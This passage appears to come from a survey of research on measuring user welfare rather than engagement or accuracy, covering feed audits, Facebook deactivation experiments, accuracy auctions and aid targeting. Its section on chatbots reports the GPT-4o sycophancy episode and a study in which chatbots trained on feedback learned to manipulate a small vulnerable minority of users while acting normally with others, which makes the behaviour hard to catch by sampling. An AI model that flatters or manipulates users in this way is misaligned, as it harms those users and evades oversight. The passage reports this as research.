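Correctly predicting what happens when the rules change gives some reason to trust a model. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2017) fits a demand model to one pricing experiment and tests its predictions in a second. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) builds a choice model from Netflix viewing records and compares it with an experiment that randomly altered recommendations, which showed which titles people switched to without relying on the model. It concludes that most of the extra viewing comes from matching titles to the right people, not just from making titles more visible, and that moderately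 popular titles gain the most. But subscribers pay no separate price for each title, so there is no ready way to convert utility into money from viewing records, and the paper reports the value of recommendations as extra engagement. The experiment can confirm that the model predicts what people will watch, but not that watching it makes them better off.

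## Experiments and audits that compare behaviour with other measures of welfare

To tell whether a platform makes people better off, researchers have to measure something besides their use of it, such as whether they wanted to see what it showed them, how satisfied they are with their lives, or how much money they would take to give it up. Researchers have done this for several social media feeds and, more recently, for chatbots.

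### An audit of Twitter's feed

Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) offers users two feeds. The chronological feed shows the latest posts from accounts they follow. The engagement feed ranks posts by the predicted chance that the user will engage with them, for example by liking, replying or lingering. Twitter's own tests showed that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether users also wanted to see the posts that the engagement feed showed them.

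In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement feed would have shown each person, hiding them as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed and mixed the two sets in random order. They asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked whether the author was hostile to the other political side, and how the reader felt about each side after reading the tweet.

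Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either feed, so comparing each person's two feeds separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of the accounts they chose to follow.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
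| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

These effects are in standard deviations. For a measure with a bell-shaped distribution, a fall of 0.18 would move the average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. Of the political tweets in the engagement feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%.

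The last two rows matter most for welfare. Overall, readers wanted the tweets in the engagement feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, so the audit doesn't show that ranking by engagement is worse than not ranking at all. But the advantage is tiny given that the engagement feed keeps people on the site longer, and it reverses for political tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring people back. Readers reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

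### A feed built from stated preferences

The researchers then used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed was bound to do well on stated preferences, since it was made from them. It also did better than the engagement feed on other measures, with less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness.

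The drawback is that almost all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, including their hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A planner who wants people to be satisfied with their feeds might accept this, but one who also cares about what people know of their opponents might not. The engagement feed did better than the chronological feed in this respect, with 16% of its political tweets coming from the other side, compared with 11%.

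Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy in how the algorithm breaks ties between tweets that a reader rated equally. Suppose she says yes to 13 of her 20 tweets and the algorithm shows her ten. It can drop the three most hostile of the 13 instead of three at random, and she still gets ten tweets that she said she wanted. This version greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. But a yes doesn't record how much she wanted a tweet. If the hostile ones were her favourites, dropping them makes her worse off in a way that a three-point scale can't show.

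The pool of tweets was also very small, and about half of it came from the engagement feed. Readers might accept polite tweets from their opponents if there were any to choose from. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and readers answered questions about every tweet, whereas they would normally scroll past most of them. The audit covers a single moment, so it can't show what people would write if the site rewarded different posts. It largely addresses the worry that readers misjudged their opponents' tone, because the language model GPT-4 produced broadly similar results from the same tweets.

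### Replies and values on X

Some kinds of engagement may reveal more about what people want than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, with 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They matched the sample to the population on ethnicity, gender and party.

Each person filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. A language model labelled each post in the person's feeds with the values it expressed. The researchers looked only at posts from accounts the person followed, and measured which values made a post more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed. They then compared the ranking of the person's own values with the ranking of the values the algorithm promoted, using a score that is 1 if the rankings are the same,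 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Compared with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Across all participants, the values in posts from followed accounts correlated at 0.30 with people's own values, while the values the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15. So people had followed accounts that suited their values, but the algorithm promoted posts from those accounts that suited them somewhat poorly. It promoted posts about rule-following, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. A replication found much the same result for Democrats, but a slight positive correlation for Republicans.

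Replies may explain this. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counts for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27. A friend's holiday photo has a 30% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply. An infuriating political claim has a 5% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply.

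Photo: 0.30 × 1 + 0.001 × 27 = 0.33

Political claim: 0.05 × 1 + 0.015 × 27 = 0.46

The political claim ranks higher even though the user is six times as likely to like the photo. If she replies to the claim, her reply raises the algorithm's estimate that she will reply to similar posts, so it shows her more of them. A company could weaken this loop without surveys by giving replies less weight in the ranking.

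Epstein and colleagues stress that they haven't tested this mechanism. Their engagement data consist of 961 events from 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. They also haven't shown that anyone is worse off. A person who rates caring above everything else may still use X for jokes and football, so a feed that doesn't match her values could be what she wants.

*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article about the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the study's figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite. The article also describes a browser extension from the research team that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) pursues the same approach. Epstein warns that such feeds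 could do little more than echo personal tastes, which is similar to the drawback that Milli's team found.

### Whether stated preferences can be trusted

The main objection to audits like these is that people may give answers that sound respectable. It is easy to say that you would rather not see angry political tweets, and you might enjoy them more than you admit. Milli's team mixed the two feeds together, so participants could not easily favour one by reputation. But they could still see which tweets were angry, so embarrassment may explain part of the result for political tweets.

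One response is to make people trade one preference off against another. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then showed the participants eight similar posts and asked them to divide ten coins among the posts to show how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. Giving more coins to fact-checking left fewer for gossip. The participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but didn't engage with them significantly more.

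The study can't show how common this gap is. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had it, so they excluded the four who didn't, and their results cover only 20 people. The test for a gap was also easy to meet. A participant only had to engage with a low-quality post after giving that kind of post at most one coin, when the average post could receive only 1.25 coins.

To reduce embarrassment further, the researchers had each participant build a feed from 15 real Facebook posts for a fictional person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top. Their feeds resembled a feed ranked by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. They contained about as much political variety as the engagement feed, unlike the stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit.

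Participants choosing for somebody else don't have to defend their own habits. However, their choices measure what they think others ought to read, which may be further from what they want for themselves. They also spent about an hour explaining every choice to a researcher, a setting in which most people would want to seem responsible. The difference in political variety may have the same cause, since it is easier to recommend opposing views than to read them.

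Another response is to ask about different parts of the experience and see whether the answers differ. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with ones based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But they felt that the second kind was a better use of their time and left them better off, and it made them more willing to pay for the service and use it again. If participants had only been trying to look good, they could have claimed to enjoy the worthier articles more too. The results also make it harder to say which feed gives people more utility, even if utility means satisfaction, because people enjoyed one feed more but felt better off with the other.

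Some answers may be unreliable because people haven't worked out what they want. A person who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered how much sarcasm she can stand. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed for Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds. A language model then interviewed some of them about gaps in their descriptions, while the others revised theirs alone with similar instructions. After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their first description and 29% preferred the old one. Those who revised alone were split almost evenly. Stated preferences therefore depend on how much help people get in forming them, and a platform that asks one quick question may get an inaccurate account of what people want.

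Survey answers may also fail to predict lasting satisfaction. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a platform. That would be surprising if people answered only to be polite. But people can also keep returning out of habit, so a platform that tests its surveys against return visits is comparing two imperfect measures.

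### Experiments that change people's feeds

Researchers can avoid asking people which posts they want by giving them different feeds and comparing how they feel afterwards. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues did this with 2,000 Bluesky users over the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they assigned each person at random to one of three feeds:

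- an engagement feed, like those on X and Facebook
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified" feed, which gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to constructive ones

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed raised the amount of moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

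The engagement feed had no significant effect on how much people posted, liked or shared. A company that tracked only those actions would have seen no reason to prefer one feed to another, even though its users enjoyed one more. The objection about respectable answers is also weaker here, because participants rated the whole platform and had only one feed each, so no obviously high-minded answer favoured the diversified feed. However, the difference in enjoyment appeared only after the election, and Bluesky's users lean left, so the result might not hold on other platforms.

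A larger experiment on X found more engagement without any clear change in well-being. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on an index of engagement than those who stayed. Their well-being was 0.03 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. From the reported figures, the true effect on well-being probably lies between an improvement of about 0.04 and a fall of 0.10. That range is consistent with no effect or a small harm, but it makes a benefit as large as the rise in engagement unlikely.

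However, general questions about life satisfaction are an insensitive measure of a feed's benefits. A better feed might save someone ten minutes a day without changing how she rates her life.

The X experiment also raises a problem for treating the accounts people choose to follow as their considered preference. Switching to the algorithm led people to follow more accounts of conservative political activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Their opinions on policy and current events had shifted in the same direction. If a feed changes what people want, a planner who aims to satisfy their preferences has to specify whether to use the ones they had before or after the change.

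### Whether less toxic feeds reduce engagement

Platforms could improve welfare without losing money if users both preferred and used feeds with less toxic content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited several hundred people to install a browser extension, which for six weeks hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group. The extension didn't need the platforms' cooperation, and the platforms' own algorithms ran as usual.

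People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer adverts and wrote less toxic posts themselves. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found signs that toxic comments make people curious, and that what people click on can differ from what makes them better off. The fall in use could mean that people had lost something they valued or that a temptation had been removed, so it doesn't prove that hiding toxic content hurt anyone.

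Other experiments suggest that platforms wouldn't always lose engagement. Milli and colleagues cite one by Piccardi and colleagues, who moved politically hostile posts lower in people's Twitter feeds and found no fall in likes or shares. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, cites a 2026 paper by Jonathan Stray and colleagues on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested ways to reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement. These findings needn't conflict with the browser experiment. Hiding a post can leave a gap in the feed, whereas moving it down leaves something else to look at. The number of likes can also hold steady while people spend less time on the site, which matters to a company that sells adverts.

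### Paying people to leave Facebook

The most direct way to test whether a platform benefits people is to take it away. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About three-fifths would do it for $102 or less. The researchers paid a random subset of that group to deactivate and used the rest as a control group.

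Because real money is at stake, users have a reason to state their true price. Someone who asks for too little may have to give up Facebook for less than it is worth to her, and someone who asks for too much may miss a payment she would have accepted. The median user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook. Judged by their choices, then, most users valued it a good deal.

Leaving Facebook, however, raised people's subjective well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. It also freed about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. Allcott and others worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on two larger experiments before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and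 leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04.

People who leave Facebook know that they have left, so they may report feeling better because they think they should. This bias does not as easily explain why people who had left Facebook in the 2018 experiment were using it about a fifth less than the comparison group weeks after they were free to return. They had presumably learned something about life without it or lost a habit, and either explanation casts some doubt on the $100 as a measure of how much Facebook benefited them.

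Both measures can still be right. A person may want Facebook to follow the news or keep in touch with a cousin, and care about those things even if they don't make her happier. A planner who defines utility as choice would then count Facebook as a benefit, while one who defines it as satisfaction would count it as a small harm. The gains in satisfaction are also averages, so some users probably felt worse.

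### Platforms that people would pay to abolish

People may also want to be on a platform only because everyone else is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, with over 1,000 American college students. They asked students to put a price on two different offers, with a chance that the researchers would carry them out:

1. The student deactivates their own account for four weeks while everyone else carries on.
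2. All participating students at the university deactivate their accounts for four weeks, including the student who is answering.

The average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if others stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave TikTok and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

The two answers about TikTok together rank three situations. The table sets the value of a campus without TikTok at zero and treats the averages as one student's answers.

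| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses TikTok, including the student | −$28 |
| Everyone except the student uses TikTok | −$87 |

As long as the others are on TikTok, the student is better off using it, at −$28 rather than −$87. Every other student is in the same position, so they all use it even though they would all prefer that it didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap. The usual reason is fear of missing out, since a student who quits while the others stay no longer gets the jokes or hears about the parties.

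The student's use of TikTok doesn't show that she benefits from its existence, even though she isn't impulsive, inattentive or confused about what it is like. She can choose only between the bottom two rows. Measuring TikTok's benefit by what people would need to be paid to give it up gives $59 a head, but the benefit of its existence is −$28. More records of individual choices wouldn't help, because no student can choose the top row on her own.

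Many surveys and experiments also don't show how people would fare if everyone left a platform. A user who says she is glad to be on TikTok may mean that she is glad not to be the only one missing. The Facebook experiments measured what happens when a person leaves while almost everyone they know stays. If being left out hurts, the improvement from everybody leaving could be larger than 0.09 standard deviations. A designer can't fix this problem by letting each user set her own time limit, because it comes from other people's use of the platform.

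The size of the effect is less certain than the reasoning behind it. College students may fear missing out more than other people, and they priced only four weeks without the apps. Students who disapprove of social media could also have used their answers to express that opinion, since any one answer was unlikely to close a campus's accounts. Users' welfare also varies. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 64% of TikTok's users and 48% of Instagram's would be better off if the platform didn't exist, so closing either one would make many users worse off.

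### User ratings and flattery in chatbots

Chatbot companies collect ratings as well as records of use. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, lets people rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. A rating resembles a stated preference, but people give it in a second or two, right after reading an answer about themselves or their work.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. It said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

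Adding a new signal can change which answer scores higher, depending on the signal's weight. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the old signal and gets a thumbs up 60% of the time, while a flattering one scores 6 and gets a thumbs up 75% of the time. If the company adds ten times the approval rate to the score, the frank answer wins by 14 to 13.5. If it adds 20 times the rate, the flattering answer wins by 21 to 20, even though the users and their ratings are the same.

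Before the launch, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the ratings. This account is OpenAI's own and gives no figures. Other changes in the same update may also have contributed to the flattery, so the account doesn't establish how much of it came from the ratings.

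Later experiments give better evidence that people rate flattery highly even when it affects them badly. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

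In the experiment on ideal preferences, asking people whether they would use a service again helped to identify the recommendations that left them better off. Here, answers to the same question favour the flattering chatbot. The difference may be that people can often tell when they have wasted an evening on sensational articles, but a person who has just been told that she was right has no reason to think anything went wrong. Cheng's team learned more by asking participants what they meant to do about the quarrel than by asking them about the chatbot. Using that measure also requires a value judgement, because some people who refuse to apologise are in the right.

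*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) compared chatbot use with measures of wellbeing among 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and they socialised less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to conversation topics, but participants chose how long to spend on the chatbot. Loneliness may therefore have led people to use it more, and heavy use could even have helped with their loneliness.

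Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the ratings of simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users rewarded manipulative answers, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with almost everyone else. Real users may show signs of vulnerability more or less clearly than simulated ones. At the same 2% rate, a company that checked a random sample of 100 conversations would expect only about two to involve such users.

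## Comparing accurate prediction with welfare as the objective

Platforms maximise clicks and ratings partly because these are easy to record. Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is an even more convenient target for developers of models that classify people. The school with the exit exam used it, and it is the standard target for models that screen loan applicants, patients or job seekers.

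### What accuracy assumes about welfare

Accuracy measures welfare correctly only under strong assumptions, which Rosenfeld and Xu state. People must benefit from correct predictions about themselves and from nothing else the model does. Everyone must benefit by the same amount, and the planner must give everyone the same welfare weight.

Suppose a travel app predicts whether each of its 100 users' trains will be late. A correct prediction is worth 1 point to each of 80 users and 10 points to each of the other 20, because they have flights to catch. The developer can choose between two models.

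| Model | Correct for the 80 | Correct for the 20 | Accuracy | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 8 | 84% | 76 + 80 = 156 |
| B | 60 | 18 | 78% | 60 + 180 = 240 |

Model A is more accurate, but users get over 50% more welfare from B when a correct prediction is worth 10 points to each of the 20 users. If it is worth v points instead, the totals are 76 + 8v for A and 60 + 18v for B, so B gives more welfare whenever v is above 1.6.

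Rosenfeld and Xu describe accuracy as a scarce resource. No model the developer can train is right about everybody, so choosing a model also means choosing who gets correct predictions. More data or a more flexible model may increase the number of correct predictions, but a developer who looks only at the total still isn't deciding who should get them. The two objectives conflict most when prediction is hard. If some model were right about all 100 users, welfare would be 280 and both objectives would favour that model.

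A developer who knows what a correct prediction is worth to each user can train the model to maximise welfare by multiplying each user's errors by that value. These values are hard to find out. If the app asks users for them, every user has a reason to give the highest number allowed, because a larger weight makes the model more likely to be right about that user. If all 100 users write 10, the weights are equal again and the app picks A.

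### Accuracy auctions

Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, propose charging some users so that users honestly report how much a correct prediction is worth to them. Suppose it is worth £5 to Fay, £2 to Gus and £6 to Hal. One model is right about Fay and Gus, and the other is right only about Hal.

1. Each user reports what a correct prediction is worth to them.
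2. The developer trains the model with the reports as weights. Here that means choosing the model that is right about Fay and Gus, whose reports total £7 against Hal's £6.
3. Each user who gets a correct prediction pays the lowest amount they could have reported and still got it. Fay pays £4, because £4 plus Gus's £2 would have matched Hal's £6. Gus pays £1 and Hal pays nothing.

These are the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, so nobody gains by misreporting. For example, Hal could get the other model by reporting more than £7, but he would then pay £7 for something worth £6 to him.

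However, that mechanism works only if the developer finds the model with the highest total value, which usually takes too long. Engineers instead minimise a smoother penalty that grows the more confidently the model is wrong. Sadi and colleagues therefore rely on a result by the economist Roger Myerson. If each person either gets an item or doesn't, and raising a report never makes anyone lose the item, then charging each recipient the lowest report that would still have got them the item makes honest reporting everyone's best strategy.

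They prove that training meets this condition. For any model, the total penalty rises in a straight line with Fay's report, with a slope proportional to Fay's own penalty. As her report grows, the model with the lowest total must have a flatter line, and so a smaller penalty for Fay. A higher report can therefore turn her prediction from wrong to right, but not from right to wrong.

Most users pay nothing, because they would get a correct prediction whatever they reported. Users pay only if the model would be wrong about them when it ignored their report. With a linear model, such users must lie close to the boundary between the two predictions, since one person's data can move the boundary only slightly. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 users are close enough that they might have to pay. With 10,000 users, each person moves the boundary about a tenth as far, so only about 0.1% are close enough,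 which is still about ten people. Sadi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the expected total payment stays below a fixed limit however many users there are.

The result depends on the type of model. A nearest-neighbour model predicts each case from the few most similar cases in its data, so one person's report can matter as much in a large dataset as in a small one. If similar people sometimes have different outcomes, total payments grow in proportion to the number of users.

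Sadi and colleagues ran experiments on simulated data and on an income-prediction task built from US census data, and had to make up how much each user valued a correct prediction. When they based these values on weekly working hours, training for welfare instead of accuracy raised welfare by up to 5% with little loss of accuracy. When they made correct predictions worth more to everyone with one of the two outcomes, welfare rose by up to 23% and accuracy fell by up to 21%. When they tested payments on the census task, at most about 20 people paid.

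The experiments used simulated values, so they show how much weighting can help if people's values differ in these ways, but not whether people's values do. They also didn't test whether real users would report honestly. Sadi and colleagues cite experiments in which people bid dishonestly even after hearing that honesty was their best strategy. As in any scheme based on willingness to pay, users who can't afford to bid what a prediction is worth to them would also get too little weight.

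Only people in the training data make the payments, while everyone who uses the finished model benefits for free. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unfair to the few who pay, especially if they mostly belong to one social group, and suggest that the developer could cover the cost.

### Fairness constraints

Developers who worry that an accurate model serves some group poorly often keep accuracy as the objective and add a fairness constraint, such as requiring the model to be equally accurate for men and women. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2020), Lily Hu and Yiling Chen show that such constraints can leave groups worse off.

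Suppose the most accurate model classifies 90% of men and 80% of women correctly, and the best model with equal accuracy for both groups classifies 75% of each correctly. Requiring equal accuracy then makes both groups worse off. A planner who follows maximin would keep the unequal model, because accuracy for the worse-off group is 80% rather than 75%. If the best equal model classified 82% of each group correctly, that planner would choose it, but a planner who maximises average accuracy would still choose the unequal model, which averages 85% if the groups are the same size.

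A welfare function can weigh a smaller gap against a lower average, whereas a constraint only limits the gap. Rosenfeld and Xu add that a constraint can fail if people don't respond as the designer expects. For example, a college may admit the same share of applicants from every group, but this does little for a group whose members rarely apply.

### When better prediction improves an allocation

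In the cases discussed so far, users want the prediction itself, but in many public programmes they want the help that a prediction may bring. A better model is only one way to get more help to those who need it.

*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (2024), by Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt, concludes that allocating help requires predicting individual need only if inequality between groups, such as schools or neighbourhoods, is low. Suppose a city can tutor 40 pupils at two schools with 100 pupils each. It could draw names at random at the needier school or pay for a model that identifies every pupil who needs help. The table shows how many of the 40 places go to pupils who need them under each method, including when the model costs as much as ten places.

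| Share in need at each school | Random draw | Free, perfect model | Perfect model that costs ten places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 36 | 40 | 30 |
| 50% and 50% | 20 | 40 | 30 |

When the schools differ greatly, the city reaches more pupils by drawing names than by paying for even a perfect model. But the draw gives nothing to the ten pupils in need at the better-off school, and a planner who thinks those ten deserve a chance may prefer the model.

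*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), by Unai Fischer-Abaigar, Christoph Kern and Juan Carlos Perdomo, compares improving predictions with expanding the capacity to help people. Suppose a job centre can coach 50 of its 1,000 clients, 100 of whom will otherwise be out of work for more than a year. If 40% of the clients its model selects are among those 100, coaching reaches 20 of them. A better model that gets 50% right would reach 25. Hiring enough coaches for 75 clients would reach 27 with the old model, even if only 36% of the 75 were among the 100. The centre therefore has to compare the price of a better model with the price of more coaches.

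The cost of gathering data matters too. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finding poor households. The most accurate was a proxy means test, which estimates a household's poverty from facts such as its size and possessions. An algorithm using phone data was less accurate but more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the phone-based method would maximise welfare for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

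Sometimes an organisation can measure its own goal but can only roughly estimate people's welfare. Esther Rolf and colleagues study this problem in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020). Suppose a lender has money for one more loan and ranks applicants by its expected profit plus the estimated benefit to the borrower. One applicant has an expected profit of 5 and an estimated benefit of 10, for a total of 15. Another has 8 and 4, for a total of 12, so the lender chooses the first.

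But suppose that the average benefit is 6 and that three-quarters of the variation in the estimates is noise. The best guess is then that each applicant's benefit is only a quarter as far from the average as the estimate is, which makes it 7 for the first and 5.5 for the second. The second applicant now has the higher total, 13.5 to 12. The lender cares about borrowers as much as before, but its welfare estimates are too noisy to justify giving up 3 in profit.

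### Waiting for more observations

Planners can often predict better by waiting, but by then some people may be beyond help. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off with a model from earlier work by Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe. For example, a charity that can pay off rent arrears for a few tenants must choose one date to do so. In each month before then, every tenant has a fixed personal risk of showing a warning sign, such as a missed payment, and the same risk of losing their home.

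The charity helps the tenants with the most warnings. It can rank tenants better after three months than after one, but by then a tenant with a monthly eviction risk of 50% has only about a 13% chance of still being housed, compared with 73% for a tenant with a 10% risk. The best time to help depends on how risk varies across the population, which the charity also has to infer from the warnings and evictions.

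One month of warnings reveals only the average risk. If 20% of tenants show a warning, everyone might have a 20% risk, or 20% might be certain to lose their homes while the rest are safe. Each further month reveals two more facts about the distribution of risk (its next two moments). AlHamidi and colleagues prove that the charity may still be unable to determine the best date, however many tenants it observes. In one of their examples, two populations produce the same data for two months, but the best date is the first month in one and the fifth in the other.

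Two months of data were enough to determine the best date in one of 30 simulated settings, three months in 16 and four months in 27. In most cases where the data determined the best date, that date had already passed. A charity could still use the result for a later group of tenants. For the current group, the best remaining choice after four months of data was nearly always to act at once.

AlHamidi and colleagues also compared ways of estimating the distribution of risk, and the one that fitted the data best didn't lead to the best decisions. With 1,000 people and two months of data, the standard fit led to a typical (root-mean-square) loss of about 6.8% of the best achievable welfare. Stopping the fitting procedure early, before it had matched the data as closely as it could, reduced the loss to about 1.4%. The early estimates were wrong in a direction that happened to discourage acting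 too soon. They warn that the advantage can reverse in other populations that fit the same data, so the result supports testing decisions directly but doesn't show that stopping early is better in general.

### Cash for the poorest or for those who gain most

Björkegren and colleagues inferred the welfare weights implied by a Mexican programme's priorities. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, instead start from a welfare function and work out which households it favours. Anti-poverty programmes usually try to find the poorest households, and analysts often judge them by how accurately they do so. But the poorest households may not gain the most from help. Having no access to land, customers or credit, for example, may keep someone poor and also limit how much they can gain from a grant.

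The study uses an experiment in rural Kenya by the charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded. The charity made one-off payments of about $1,000 to eligible households, which made up between 35% and 40% of households in the villages that received money. The experiment randomised 653 villages, according to the team's project description. The researchers had survey data on 4,749 eligible households, both in villages that received money and in villages that didn't.

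They wanted to predict how much each household would consume without the payment and how much the payment would raise its consumption. No household's records can show both, so the researchers used a machine learning method that groups similar households and compares those that got the money with those that didn't. It used 16 facts that a government might collect, such as household size, land and livestock. They trained it on four-fifths of the households, made predictions for the rest, and repeated this with many different splits.

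They then compared the poorer half of the households with the half predicted to gain most. Without the payment, people in the poorer half consumed 45% less than people in the half predicted to gain most. But the payment raised annual household consumption by $405 in the half predicted to gain most and $247 in the poorer half, in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. Only 26% of the poorer half were also in the half predicted to gain most.

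Household size accounts for much of this. The poorer households had about three members on average, and the biggest gainers had about six. Dividing the gains by these averages gives roughly $83 a person in the poorer half and $67 among the biggest gainers. The larger households still gain more in total because they have more members, so a utilitarian planner who measures utility by consumption would favour them. Widows headed 36% of households in the poorer half, compared with 12% among the biggest gainers.

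The researchers gave each person's consumption y a welfare score of −exp(−αy) to see how the choice depends on the planner's aversion to inequality. When α is close to zero, the planner adds up consumption. As α rises, an extra dollar for a poorer person counts for increasingly more than one for a richer person. The table expresses α as how much more a dollar counts for a person who consumes $500 a year than for one who consumes $900, which is roughly the gap between the two groups. In each case, the planner can pay half the households.

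| Value of a dollar at $500 relative to $900 | Share of the poorer half paid | Share of the biggest gainers paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 20 | 91% | 35% |
| 400 | 96% | 29% |

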